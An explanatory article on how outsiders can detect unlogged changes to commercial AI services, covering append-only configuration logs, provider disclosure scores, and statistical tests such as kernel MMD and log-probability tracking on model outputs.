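# Testing an AI service's outputs to find changes missing from its configuration log

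## What can a configuration log not show about itself?

An AI service is a language model that a provider runs on its own computers and customers use over the internet. A customer sends a prompt to an endpoint (one address at which one provider serves one named model) and gets text back. That text depends on both the prompt and the served configuration. The served configuration consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the numerical precision at which the hardware stores them, a system prompt (usually hidden text that the provider puts before the customer's words), filters, routing rules, sampling settings and the serving software. The provider can change any of these at any time without changing the model's name.

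Anyone who relies on an earlier test of an AI service needs to know whether the service has changed since. A regulator who checked the model's safety in March, for example, can't tell in June whether the same system is still answering. One remedy is a configuration log, a public record in which the provider enters each change to the served configuration. The log is append-only, meaning that the provider can add entries but can't alter or remove old ones without outsiders noticing. It is good evidence of the changes it contains, but it can't show whether the provider left any out. To find missing changes, outsiders have to look elsewhere, usually in the service's own answers.

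### Integrity without completeness

Logs of this kind are usually modeled on Certificate Transparency, a scheme for publishing the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies that the log software runs each entry through a hash function, which turns any data into a short string that changes if the data change. The software then hashes those strings in pairs and repeats this with the results until a single string, the root, remains.

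Anyone who holds the root can ask for two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof is the short list of neighbouring hashes that a checker needs to recompute the root from one entry; if the result matches, the entry is in the log. A consistency proof takes an old root and a new one and shows that everything under the old root is still there, unaltered, under the new one. These proofs stay small. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes. (One loophole remains: a dishonest operator can show different logs to different people, so they have to compare the roots they hold.)

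Both proofs check only what is already in the log. If a provider swaps in cheaper weights without logging the change, every old entry still verifies and the new root still extends the old one. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026), a paper on logging the decisions that govern AI agents, observes that tamper-evident logs in general give a verifier nothing to check when nobody recorded the event.

Financial auditors' standard on assessing risk distinguishes occurrence (the recorded events happened) from completeness (every event is in the record). In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) borrows that distinction and proves that no amount of cryptographic evidence of occurrence can establish completeness. Zhao writes about the logs that AI agents keep of their own actions, but the argument applies to configuration logs with little change.

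If three changes are logged, the log and its signatures are identical whether the provider made only those three or also made a fourth that it didn't log. Any rule that uses only the log must therefore return the same verdict in both cases. Either "complete" or "incomplete" would be wrong in one of them, so a rule that never errs can only return "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and outside copies of the log don't help, because they certify only the three entries, which are genuine in both cases.

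The proof assumes that the rule uses only what the provider wrote. A record from someone the provider doesn't control can make the two histories distinguishable. Zhao cites a supporting experiment in which Dai and colleagues planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's controlling software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a separate log outside the software flagged all 28. Zhao also notes that one well-documented exception is enough to refute a claim of completeness, but supporting the claim takes a record that would have shown any exception.

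The nearest thing an AI service has to a second record is the answers its customers receive. This record is imperfect because the provider produces the answers as well as the log, but the provider can't stop sending answers and stay in business.

Certificate Transparency relies on browsers to make its logs complete. Laurie and colleagues expect browsers eventually to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which leaves issuers little choice but to log everything. A customer of an AI service normally can't enforce logging this way, because the text arrives with nothing tying it to a log entry. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) also points out that a transparency log can hold the records a verifier needs if somebody supplies rules about what must go in. The rule is easy to state for certificates, but for a served configuration somebody has to decide whether a new graphics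 driver needs to be logged.

### What there is to log

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that a provider can make after release into three layers.

- **Model layer:** changes to the weights, through further training, distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one) or quantization (storing the weights at lower precision, which saves memory and money).
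- **System layer:** changes to what surrounds the weights. This covers the system prompt, the classifiers that screen requests and answers, document retrieval, tools, routing, the computing budget for each answer, and the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model works on.
- **Surface layer:** differences in where the customer meets the model. A chatbot and an API (the interface for other programs) can behave differently under one model name, and a provider can swap models in the middle of a conversation.

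Current rules on AI mostly attach to the model layer, they note, although many of the changes happen in the system layer.

The case of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, shows how much a system-layer change can do and how a public record of such changes can fall short. On 14 May 2025 somebody altered the system prompt of the Grok account on X without authorization, so that it gave a set response on a political topic. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could review every change. The published prompts would be more or less a configuration log for one component.

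Later that year Grok began producing antisemitic posts, and xAI quoted a line of the system prompt as part of the cause. The software developer Willison noticed that the line was missing from the prompt's published history, as described in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Willison called xAI's manual process for updating that history inadequate and urged the company to automate it.

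A configuration log can miss changes even when the company keeps it in good faith. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. An employee who changes a prompt without permission is unlikely to record it in the log.

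The three layers leave out the serving software and the hardware, which also affect outputs. Chauvin and colleagues list versions of CUDA (Nvidia's software for running programs on its chips), the low-level routines that do the arithmetic, and the particular set of chips in use. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) say a deployment record should hold the model version, prompt policies, decoding settings, retrieval and tool settings and safety layers, but not every low-level setting. That seems sensible, since an auditor has to read the record. But outputs can then change for reasons that nobody was required to log, so a log can be complete only relative to a rule about what to enter.

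### What providers disclose now

In an August 2026 paper, Abraham and Bucknall measured how far companies are from doing any of this. They scored nine companies that serve their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that mostly serve other companies' models. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about model providers, worth up to 37 points. They used only evidence that an outsider can find in public documents and ordinary API responses. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points, ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

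| What an outsider can find | Model providers |
|---|---|
| Version or date identifiers in the API | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog or release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented identifier for one fixed version | 5 of 9 |
| Notes on behaviour changes to existing versions | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Changelog notes that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A list of which version each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
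| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
| A way to check that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

The count for behaviour changes is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall write "four of nine" and give the score as 3/9 in the same sentence. On either count, providers announce launches and prices much more reliably than they document changes to a model that customers already use.

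The aliases in the table are names that stay fixed while the model behind them moves. DeepSeek's `deepseek-chat` passed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek did at least publish those. The single provider that names the exact version it evaluated is Anthropic, and even there the trail stops at the API, because the model name in a response is only the provider's own assertion. Nothing public confirms that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name match the ones in the evaluation. Chatbots are more opaque still: none of the seven providers with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using. (Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly do so.)

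Among the hosts, only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it served each model. It listed OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b at MXFP4, a four-bit format, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the precision. Replicate identified its deployments most precisely, giving each a hash of its contents. According to Abraham and Bucknall, this lets an evaluator verify later that the served files are bit-for-bit identical to the ones the evaluator tested. A customer presumably still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies. Abraham and Bucknall also stress that a low score reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

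Judging by the scorecard, none of the nine model providers ran a real configuration log in 2026. This is an inference, since the scorecard has no question specifically about append-only logs, but it is a fairly safe one. Wherever every provider scored zero, Abraham and Bucknall looked for counterexamples, and they found no public mechanism that ties the served configuration to a published record.

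A small host called Tinfoil has the closest thing to one. Its *Backend infrastructure* describes a configuration file for each deployment that pins the model weights, software images and virtual machine version. Each release of that file produces a set of expected measurements, which are published in an append-only log. The model runs in a secure enclave, a virtual machine whose memory the host's own staff can't read, and the processor signs a report of what it booted. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks the enclave that routes requests against its logged release, and the router does the same for the enclave that holds the model. If Tinfoil changed a measured component without logging it, these checks would fail and customers would lose access. This applies the refusal rule of Certificate Transparency to AI. All this is the company's own account. Tinfoil (2026) wrote in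 February that it had seen no other inference provider offer such a guarantee about weights.

Apple has something similar for the AI features on its devices. In the design described in Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* (2024), an append-only log holds measurements of all the server code, and a user's device will send data only to servers whose measurements match a logged release. Apple commits to logging code, but its list of what the log holds doesn't mention weights or system prompts. In June 2026 the company began extending the system to Google's data centres, with the full protections due to arrive gradually over that summer, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Google had an outside auditor check the design of its own Private AI Compute at launch and put deeper independent verification on its roadmap. The security firm NCC Group (2025) included that system's transparency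 log in its review.

### Why the same prompt gets different answers

Customers without an enclave to check can examine only the service's answers. They can't detect a change by saving one answer and comparing it with the answer to the same prompt a week later, because two answers often differ when nothing has changed.

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a score, z, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws the next token at random. The probability of token i is

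P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. If only two tokens were in the running, with scores of 2 and 1, then at T = 1 the first would come up 73% of the time. At T = 0.5 it would come up 88% of the time, and as T approaches zero it wins every draw. The log probability, or logprob, of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability at T = 1, here about −0.31 for the first token. Some endpoints return logprobs for the few likeliest tokens on request. A test that uses them is a grey-box test; a test that sees only the text is a black-box test.

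Setting the temperature to zero removes random sampling, but not all of the variation. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and a request's scores depend slightly on what else is in the batch. Successive requests may also run on different chips. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the letter "x" over two weeks in August 2025 and found that the logprobs of the first token in the reply varied around their averages. When two tokens are nearly tied, this variation can change which one has the higher score.

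A tester can compare which answers the service returns and how often it returns each one, because a different answer does not by itself prove that the configuration changed.

### The two-sample test

The standard tool for that comparison is a two-sample test. The tester collects a reference sample of outputs and a new sample, and asks whether both could have come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is that they did.

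Suppose an endpoint answered "yes" to a question 9 times out of 10 last week and 3 times out of 10 today, a gap of six. If nothing has changed, the labels "last week" and "today" are arbitrary, and every other way of splitting the twenty answers into two groups of ten was just as likely. There are 184,756 such splits, and about 2% of them give a gap of six or more in either direction. That 2% is the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. This is a permutation test. With larger samples, the tester shuffles the answers a few thousand times instead of checking every split.

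The tester chooses a threshold in advance and raises an alarm when the p-value falls below it. The example would raise an alarm at a threshold of 5% but not at 1%. If outputs from the two dates are interchangeable under the null hypothesis, the threshold also sets the false-alarm rate, which is the probability that the test reports a change when nothing changed.

Power is the probability that the test detects a change of a given kind that happened. It depends on the size of the change and the number of samples, and it is low with only ten answers in each group. If the endpoint had answered "yes" 9 times in the first group and 8 times in the second, the p-value would be 1, because 17 is odd and every possible split of the "yes" answers has a gap of at least one. A real drop from 90% to 80% could easily produce those counts. More samples raise the power, while a stricter threshold reduces false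 alarms but lowers the power. A test that finds no change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed, unless the tester knows the test's power against the change in question.

### Which reference?

Everything so far takes the reference sample for granted, but where it should come from depends on what the tester wants to know.

To test whether an endpoint serves the model that the provider names, the tester needs reference outputs from weights they trust and run themselves, or from another endpoint they trust. Running the weights is feasible for open-weight models, though sometimes expensive, but nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed model. A mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the log is missing a change, because the provider may have logged that it serves a quantized copy.

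A tester can also check whether the endpoint has changed since last week by comparing its current outputs with its earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues define the general problem as comparing two APIs, which can be the same API at two different times. Comparing one API over time works for closed models and doesn't require trusting anyone's weights. It is also the most important comparison for checking whether a log is complete, because a log lists dated changes. If the test detects a change between two dates, the tester can look for a log entry from that period.

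A provider that served the wrong weights from the first day and never changed them will pass an output test every time. A tester also can't collect the reference sample after the fact, so one who starts in June can establish nothing about May. An alarm doesn't identify which layer changed. Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish a new system prompt from a new chip because, they argue, any systematic difference can upset the people who depend on the outputs.

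## How does a maximum mean discrepancy test compare two sets of outputs?

A tester can compare two sets of yes-or-no answers by counting how often each answer appears. But most answers from a language model are about a paragraph long, and two samples of them may contain no repeats. Llama-3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10²⁵⁵ different 50-token answers. A few hundred samples are too few to estimate how often each one appears, so the test has to measure how similar different answers are.

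In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin adapted a general statistical test from *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) to compare the outputs of AI services. They use "model equality testing" to mean running a two-sample test on model outputs. If two sets of answers come from the same source, an answer should be about as similar to the answers in the other set as to the rest of its own set. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions, measures how far the answers depart from this pattern.

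### From prompts to a p-value

The tester first chooses prompts, a maximum answer length and the sampling settings. The prompts should resemble the use the tester cares about, because the test can only find changes that alter the answers to them. Gao and colleagues sample at a temperature of 1. At temperature zero, a tester would learn only the most likely token at each step, and a change can alter the probabilities of all the other tokens while leaving that one the most likely.

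Next the tester collects N outputs from the reference and N from the endpoint, picking one of the prompts at random each time. Each output is a prompt together with its answer. To compare them, the tester needs a kernel, a function k that takes two outputs and returns a number for how similar they are. The exact-match kernel, for example, returns 1 if the two are identical and 0 otherwise. If P is the reference's distribution and Q the endpoint's, the MMD is

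MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2 E[k(p, q)]

Here p and p′ are two separate outputs from the reference, q and q′ are two from the endpoint, and E is the average over all possible draws. E[k(p, p′)] is the average similarity within the reference, E[k(q, q′)] is the average similarity within the endpoint, and E[k(p, q)] is the average similarity between them. The factor of 2 on the last average balances it against the other two. If P and Q are the same distribution, all three averages are equal, so the MMD is zero.

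The name comes from an equivalent definition. Take a class of functions that each assign a score to an output, and find the function whose mean score differs most between the two sources. That largest difference in means is the distance, and the kernel determines which functions belong to the class. (Strictly, the formula above gives the square of this distance. Gao and colleagues call the square the MMD, so their figures are all squared distances.)

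They also set the similarity to zero whenever two outputs have different prompts. Otherwise, many of the test's comparisons would be between answers to unrelated prompts, such as their prompts about a bank and about horror films. If all prompts are equally likely, the overall MMD is then proportional to the average distance across prompts.

The tester doesn't know the true averages, so they use sample averages instead. Within each source, they average k over all pairs of outputs except those that pair an output with itself. Those pairs always have perfect similarity, so including them would make each source look more uniform than it is. Between the sources, the tester averages k over all N² pairs. Gretton and colleagues show that the resulting estimate is right on average. It is negative when the two samples are more alike than expected by chance.

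To judge whether an estimate is larger than chance would explain, a tester who runs the reference weights can simulate comparisons with no real difference. The tester repeatedly draws both sets of outputs from the reference and computes the estimate each time. Gao and colleagues did this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of these simulated estimates that are at least as large as the estimate for the endpoint.

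Simulation requires many extra outputs from the reference. A tester checking a log usually can't collect them, because the reference is the endpoint's own answers from last month. That tester has to use the permutation procedure from the yes-or-no example instead, recomputing the estimate after each shuffle. Permutation can in principle have less power than simulation, but Gao and colleagues found the same trends with both.

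### An example by hand

Suppose the tester sends one prompt whose answer should be A or B. The reference returns A, A, A, B and the endpoint returns A, B, B, B. The calculation with the exact-match kernel takes three steps.

- **Within the reference:** there are six pairs of answers and three of them match (the three ways to pair up the As), so the average similarity is 0.5.
- **Within the endpoint:** three of the six pairs match here too, so the average is again 0.5.
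- **Between the two:** there are sixteen pairs. The reference's three As each match the endpoint's one A, and its one B matches the endpoint's three Bs. That makes six matches, for an average of 0.375.

The estimate is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25.

To get a p-value, pool the eight answers and consider every way of splitting them into two groups of four. There are 70.

| As in the first group | Number of splits | MMD estimate |
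|---|---|---|
| 4 or 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 or 1 | 32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 36 | −0.33 |

The observed estimate was 0.25, and 34 of the 70 splits give an estimate at least that large. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or about 0.49, so a gap of this size is no evidence of a change. If the reference had returned AAAA and the endpoint BBBB, the estimate would have been 2. Only two splits give an estimate that large, so the p-value would have been 2/70, or about 0.03.

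No result with four answers from each source can have a smaller p-value than that. At a 5% threshold, the test would report a difference only if the two sources had no answers in common, and at 1% it could never report one. With 40 answers from each source in the same proportions (30 As and 10 Bs against 10 As and 30 Bs), the p-value would be below 0.0001.

Gretton and colleagues show that when the possible answers form a short list, the exact-match MMD simplifies to the sum of the squared differences in each answer's probability. If the true probability of A is 75% for the reference and 25% for the endpoint, the true MMD is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The estimate from samples with exactly those proportions was only 0.25, because it is corrected for the gap that two samples of four tend to have by chance. An even split gives an estimate below zero for the same reason.

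### How many shuffles?

With 250 outputs from each source, there are about 10¹⁴⁹ ways to split the pool, so the tester tries a random sample of them. According to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022), people usually use between 100 and 1,000 shuffles, and the resulting threshold is valid at any sample size. The same paper describes the repeated computation as a serious burden and offers a faster but less powerful test. The burden is small for an audit like this because the test compares only outputs from the same prompt, which leaves about 5,000 pairs if there are 25 prompts. The similarities also need to be computed only once, since shuffling the labels doesn't change them.

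If b of B shuffles give a discrepancy at least as large as the real split's, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). Phipson and Smyth (2010) recommend this formula in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. The added 1s count the real split, which is itself one of the possible splits, as it was among the 70. Without them, the formula would be b/B, which can be zero, and a p-value can't be.

Suppose a tester uses 100 shuffles, treats the plain share as the p-value, and raises an alarm when it is 1% or lower. By Phipson and Smyth's formula, the real false-alarm rate is 2/101, about twice the intended rate. The problem gets worse as the number of tests grows. In Phipson and Smyth's example, a study tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each, and about 30 genes would get a p-value of exactly zero even if none of them differed. No later correction for the number of tests can remove a zero. Someone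 who tests hundreds of endpoints every day would have the same problem. PyPI's *Model Equality Testing*, the page for the Python package that Gao and colleagues released, gives an example with 100 shuffles, which is fine for one test at 5% but coarse for anything stricter.

Shuffling also assumes that the outputs are independent, which Phipson and Smyth count among the few assumptions that permutation tests make. A host can break this assumption by storing answers and reusing them for similar requests. Gao and colleagues note that the host Fireworks AI disclosed such a cache.

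### Choosing a kernel

The kernel determines which differences the test can find. Gao and colleagues compared three main candidates. The first is the exact-match kernel introduced earlier, which they call one-hot. The all-substrings kernel takes every string of tokens that occurs in both answers, multiplies its counts in the two answers, and adds up the products. The Hamming kernel counts the positions where both answers have the same token. It first pads short answers with a special token, so differences in length also affect the result.

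Here is how they score two pairs of short answers, treating each word as one token and ignoring the padding.

| Pair of answers | Exact match | All substrings | Hamming |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| "the cat sat" and "then the cat sat" | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The Hamming kernel looks like the crudest of the three, since one extra word at the start removes all the similarity between two outputs. Unlike the Hamming kernel, the other two are universal, which means that the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. With enough samples, a test that uses either one will detect any difference between the distributions.

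The exact-match test can need a very large number of outputs, however. It measures whether identical answers occur more often within each source than between the two. If the tester has ten 50-token answers per prompt from each source, there may be no identical answers. Every similarity is then zero, every split gives an estimate of zero, and the p-value is 1 however different the sources are. In the simulations described below, the exact-match test detected quantization and watermarking of Llama-3 8B about 5% of the time when the prompts came from Wikipedia in several languages. A test that raised alarms at random could do as well. On programming tasks, where answers presumably repeat more often, the exact-match test detected four-bit quantization 77% of the time.

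The exact-match kernel works well when the tester can keep the number of possible answers small. *AgentProv* (2026) does this by asking a model to choose among a fixed set of tools. Two outputs match if they come from the same prompt template and the model picked the same option. Matches are therefore common, and with enough samples the test can detect any difference in the choices.

For free text, the Hamming kernel works better because it can use partial matches between answers that never repeat in full. A tester may never get the same paragraph twice, but will often get the same token in the third position. The Hamming kernel is the sum of the exact-match kernels for the individual positions, so the Hamming MMD is the sum of the exact-match distances at those positions. In effect, the test compares the mix of tokens at each of 50 positions and adds up the differences. When Gao and colleagues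 held the sample at 250 outputs and lengthened the answers from 1 token to 50, the Hamming test kept its power best. The all-substrings test also kept its power well, but it was so slow that they ran only a fifth as many repetitions.

A more forgiving measure uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one answer into the other. It counts "then the cat sat" as a near copy of "the cat sat". But a test using this measure detected the changes to Llama-3 8B only about 15% of the time, while the Hamming test detected them 79% of the time or more. This is probably because the similarity score was e raised to minus the distance. Two answers that are 20 edits apart score about two billionths, so the measure hardly differs from checking for an exact match.

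The Hamming test is efficient, but it compares only how often each token appears at each position, so it can't reliably detect a change that leaves those frequencies the same. Suppose the reference answers "hot tea" half of the time and "iced coffee" the other half, while the endpoint answers "hot coffee" or "iced tea" equally often. The two never give the same answer, but both have "hot" in the first position half of the time and "tea" in the second position half of the time. The Hamming MMD is therefore zero, and collecting more answers won't help. An exact-match test would detect this change quickly.

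Testers can't choose between kernels by comparing their MMDs, because multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the MMD by the same constant. *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) makes this point and compares kernels by the power of the tests they produce instead.

A better kernel can't fully solve the problem of small samples. Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test can guarantee high power at a fixed sample size without assumptions about the kind of difference. In a version of their construction for an AI service, a host records 62,500 of a model's answers to a prompt, shuts the model down, and then replies with random picks from the recording. A tester who collects 250 answers will draw 250 different entries about 60% of the time. In those cases, no test can detect the change, because the answers have the same distribution as 250 fresh ones from the model. Useful claims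 about power therefore have to be about particular changes, and testers have to try those changes to measure it.

### How the test did in simulations

Before trying the test on 31 commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues measured its power to detect changes they had made themselves. They used a model's published weights at full 32-bit precision as the reference. The altered versions either stored the same weights in 16 bits (fp16), 8 bits (int8) or 4 bits (nf4), or added a watermark, which biases the choice of tokens so that someone can later recognise the text as the provider's.

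Each of the 25 prompts gave the model a random 100-character passage from Wikipedia, in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian, and told it to continue the paragraph. Answers were at most 50 tokens long. With an average of 10 samples per prompt from each source and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4%, the highest of the tests compared. Each power estimate came from 100 repetitions and was then averaged over ten sets of prompts.

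The results vary a lot around the median. Here is how often the Hamming test caught each change in the five models it covers, excluding fp16.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit (nf4) | 8-bit (int8) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |

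The test easily detected the same 8-bit quantization in Llama-3.1 70B, but in Llama-3.1 8B it raised alarms barely more often than with no change. Changes to Google's Gemma-2 9B, which was tested separately, were even harder to detect. The test caught 4-bit quantization 12% of the time and 8-bit quantization 6% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate.

The choice of prompts mattered as much as the model. The test always caught 8-bit quantization of Llama-3 8B with 25 French passages, but caught it 11% of the time with 25 English ones. Using more prompts also helped, as long as the total number of samples grew in proportion. It seems sensible to use many prompts in several languages, since the tester rarely knows beforehand where a change will show up.

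The test's power is hard to estimate for anyone checking the log of a closed model. A tester with open weights can make a quantized copy and measure the test's power against it, but only the provider can do that for a closed model. The table also suggests that results from one model are a poor guide to another, even within the same family.

The main exception to the Hamming test's lead was the change to 16-bit precision (fp16). The test's power to detect this change started low and rose slowly as the sample grew to 100 per prompt, while other tests eventually detected it every time. Gao and colleagues infer that 16-bit and 32-bit versions differ in ways the Hamming kernel doesn't capture. This hardly matters for most customers, because both precisions are widely accepted. But if a log's rules require an entry for every change of precision, the Hamming test could easily miss an unlogged change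 to fp16.

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) was easier to detect. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3 8B on 1,000 examples with a low learning rate, which limits how far each training step moves the weights. They trained one version on Wikipedia text and another on computer code, then tested both on Wikipedia passages. After a single pass through the data, or 42 steps, the test's power was above 50% in both cases. Because the test could detect training on code using only Wikipedia passages, testers can catch some changes without guessing what the provider changed. Differences in temperature were even easier to detect. An endpoint set to 0.5 or 1.5 instead of 1 failed the test at least 97% of the time.

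Chauvin and colleagues later tried the test on smaller changes, where it did worse than two alternatives.

### Characters instead of tokens

All the results so far compare tokens, but many endpoints return plain text without token boundaries, and different models divide text into tokens differently. To test a live service or compare two unrelated models, the tester usually has to compare the answers character by character. The package described on PyPI does this by converting each answer to Unicode characters and padding all the answers to the same length.

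This lowers the test's power. For Llama-3 8B, the detection rate fell from 100% to 62% for watermarking, from 93% to 38% for 4-bit quantization, and from 79% to 30% for 8-bit quantization. Taking 50 samples per prompt instead of 10 raised all three rates to at least 96%.

The characters carry no more information than the tokens did, but they spread it over as many as 1,000 positions instead of 50. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) found the same pattern in simpler data. Kernel tests lose power when the number of dimensions rises but the information that separates two distributions stays the same. The test on characters presumably loses further power because replacing one word with a longer one shifts every character after it.

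Even so, when Gao and colleagues compared outputs from 13 models, including five from OpenAI, the test detected nearly every swap between models 100% of the time. The exceptions were swaps within the Llama family, such as Llama-3 8B for Llama-3.1 8B, which it detected 76% of the time. A provider that secretly substituted a competitor's model would therefore be much easier to catch than one that compressed its own.

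A tester can also use the size of the MMD to judge how serious an alarm is. Estimated distances between the 13 models were usually smaller within a family than between models of similar size from different families. The p-value is not suitable for this purpose because it shrinks as the sample grows, even if the difference stays the same.

### Allowing for two acceptable configurations

Hosts commonly run open-weight models at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision, and Gao and colleagues didn't want to fault a host for choosing either. Their null hypothesis is therefore that the endpoint's outputs match those of the 32-bit weights or those of the 16-bit weights. A null hypothesis like this, which more than one distribution can satisfy, is called composite.

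The tester collects a reference sample from each version and tests the endpoint against each one, which gives two p-values. The tester raises an alarm only if both p-values are below the threshold, so an endpoint that matches either version should pass.

Testing against both references doesn't require a stricter threshold. Running several tests usually does, because each one is another chance of a false alarm, but here an alarm requires both p-values to be below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the endpoint really serves the 32-bit version. A false alarm would then require the p-value against the 32-bit reference to be below 1%, which happens at most 1% of the time. The same reasoning applies if the endpoint serves the 16-bit version, and it extends to any number of acceptable versions.

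In practice the limit didn't always hold. Gao and colleagues checked the rule on eight combinations of model and task. With genuine 32-bit weights, the rate was between 0% and 4% in seven of them and 10% in the eighth, where Llama-3.1 8B wrote code.

The rule also reduces the test's power, since a changed endpoint must differ detectably from both references. For Llama-3 8B on the Wikipedia prompts, again comparing characters, the test detected 4-bit quantization 9% of the time, 8-bit quantization 7% of the time and the watermark 30% of the time. Part of this drop comes from the stricter threshold of 1%. Longer answers on a programming task raised the detection rate for 4-bit quantization to 100%, but the rate for 8-bit quantization was only 1%.

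If a configuration log lists several configurations as current, a tester could use the same rule by collecting a reference sample for each and raising an alarm only if the endpoint matches none of them. This would not cover an endpoint that mixes configurations. If a provider sends half of its requests to the 32-bit version and half to the 16-bit version, the combined outputs match neither reference. The MMD from the mixture to each version is a quarter of the MMD between the two versions, so a small sample would probably miss the difference, but a large enough one could raise an alarm even though every answer came from a logged configuration. To prevent that, the tester needs a reference sample with the same mixture, so the log would have to record the proportions.

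## How can a single output token reveal a change?

Gao and colleagues' test needs a few hundred answers of up to 50 tokens each, so running it every hour is expensive. Chauvin and colleagues developed two methods that use only the first token of each answer, with prompts as short as one letter. One, log probability tracking, is a grey-box test, so it works only on endpoints that return logprobs. The other, B3IT (Black-Box Border Input Tracking), needs only the text.

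### Log probability tracking

Chauvin and colleagues presented log probability tracking in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The tester sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities (logprobs) of the most likely first tokens. Endpoints that support this return 5 to 20 logprobs, depending on the provider. The tester sends the same request N times in each of two periods. In the experiments, N was 10.

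A sampled token shows only which token won one draw, whereas logprobs show the model's probabilities for several tokens directly. But logprobs also vary a little between identical requests, so the tester can't simply check whether they are equal. Instead, the tester averages each token's logprob within each period and computes

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Here āᵢ is the average logprob of token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens that appeared in either period. S is therefore the average gap per token.

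The list of returned tokens can differ between responses, since the 20th most likely token in one may be the 21st in the next. When a token is missing from a response, the tester fills in the lowest logprob in that response. The token's real logprob can't be higher than that, or the endpoint would have returned the token.

Suppose an endpoint returns logprobs for only the two most likely tokens, and the tester sends two requests each week. Last week both responses listed "Hello" and "It", and this week both list "Hello" and "Hi".

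| Average logprob | "Hello" | "It" | "Hi" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last week | −0.60 | −1.60 | −1.60 (filled in) |
| This week | −0.40 | −1.80 (filled in) | −1.80 |
| Gap | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

S is 0.20. The real gap for "It" is at least that large, because its average this week can't be above −1.80. For "Hi", the filled-in value may even give the wrong direction of change, because the token's real logprob could have risen from −2.50. S would still show a difference, though smaller than the real one.

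A permutation test turns S into a p-value. Suppose each week's two responses were 0.02 above and 0.02 below the averages in the table. There are six ways to split the four responses into two pairs. The real split and the same split with the weeks swapped give an S of 0.20, and the other four give 0.04 or zero. The p-value is the share of splits with an S at least as large as the real one, which is 2/6, or about 0.33. Although the gap between weeks is five times the gap within them, four responses are too few to give a lower p-value. With ten responses from each week, an equally clear separation would give a p-value of about 0.00001.

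Chauvin and colleagues use as the p-value the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. A tester who repeats the test every hour would do better to add 1 to both the count of those shuffles and the total number of shuffles, as Phipson and Smyth recommend.

### Why the first token reflects changes elsewhere

Fine-tuning a model on legal documents, for example, can change even its reply to "x". The model computes the score of every possible first token by passing the prompt through all of its layers, so the scores depend on weights throughout the model. Fine-tuning and quantization typically alter all the weights, not only those that matter for one subject. Presumably for the same reason, Gao and colleagues could use Wikipedia passages to detect that a model had been trained on computer code. A new system prompt also shifts the scores, because the model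 reads it before the "x".

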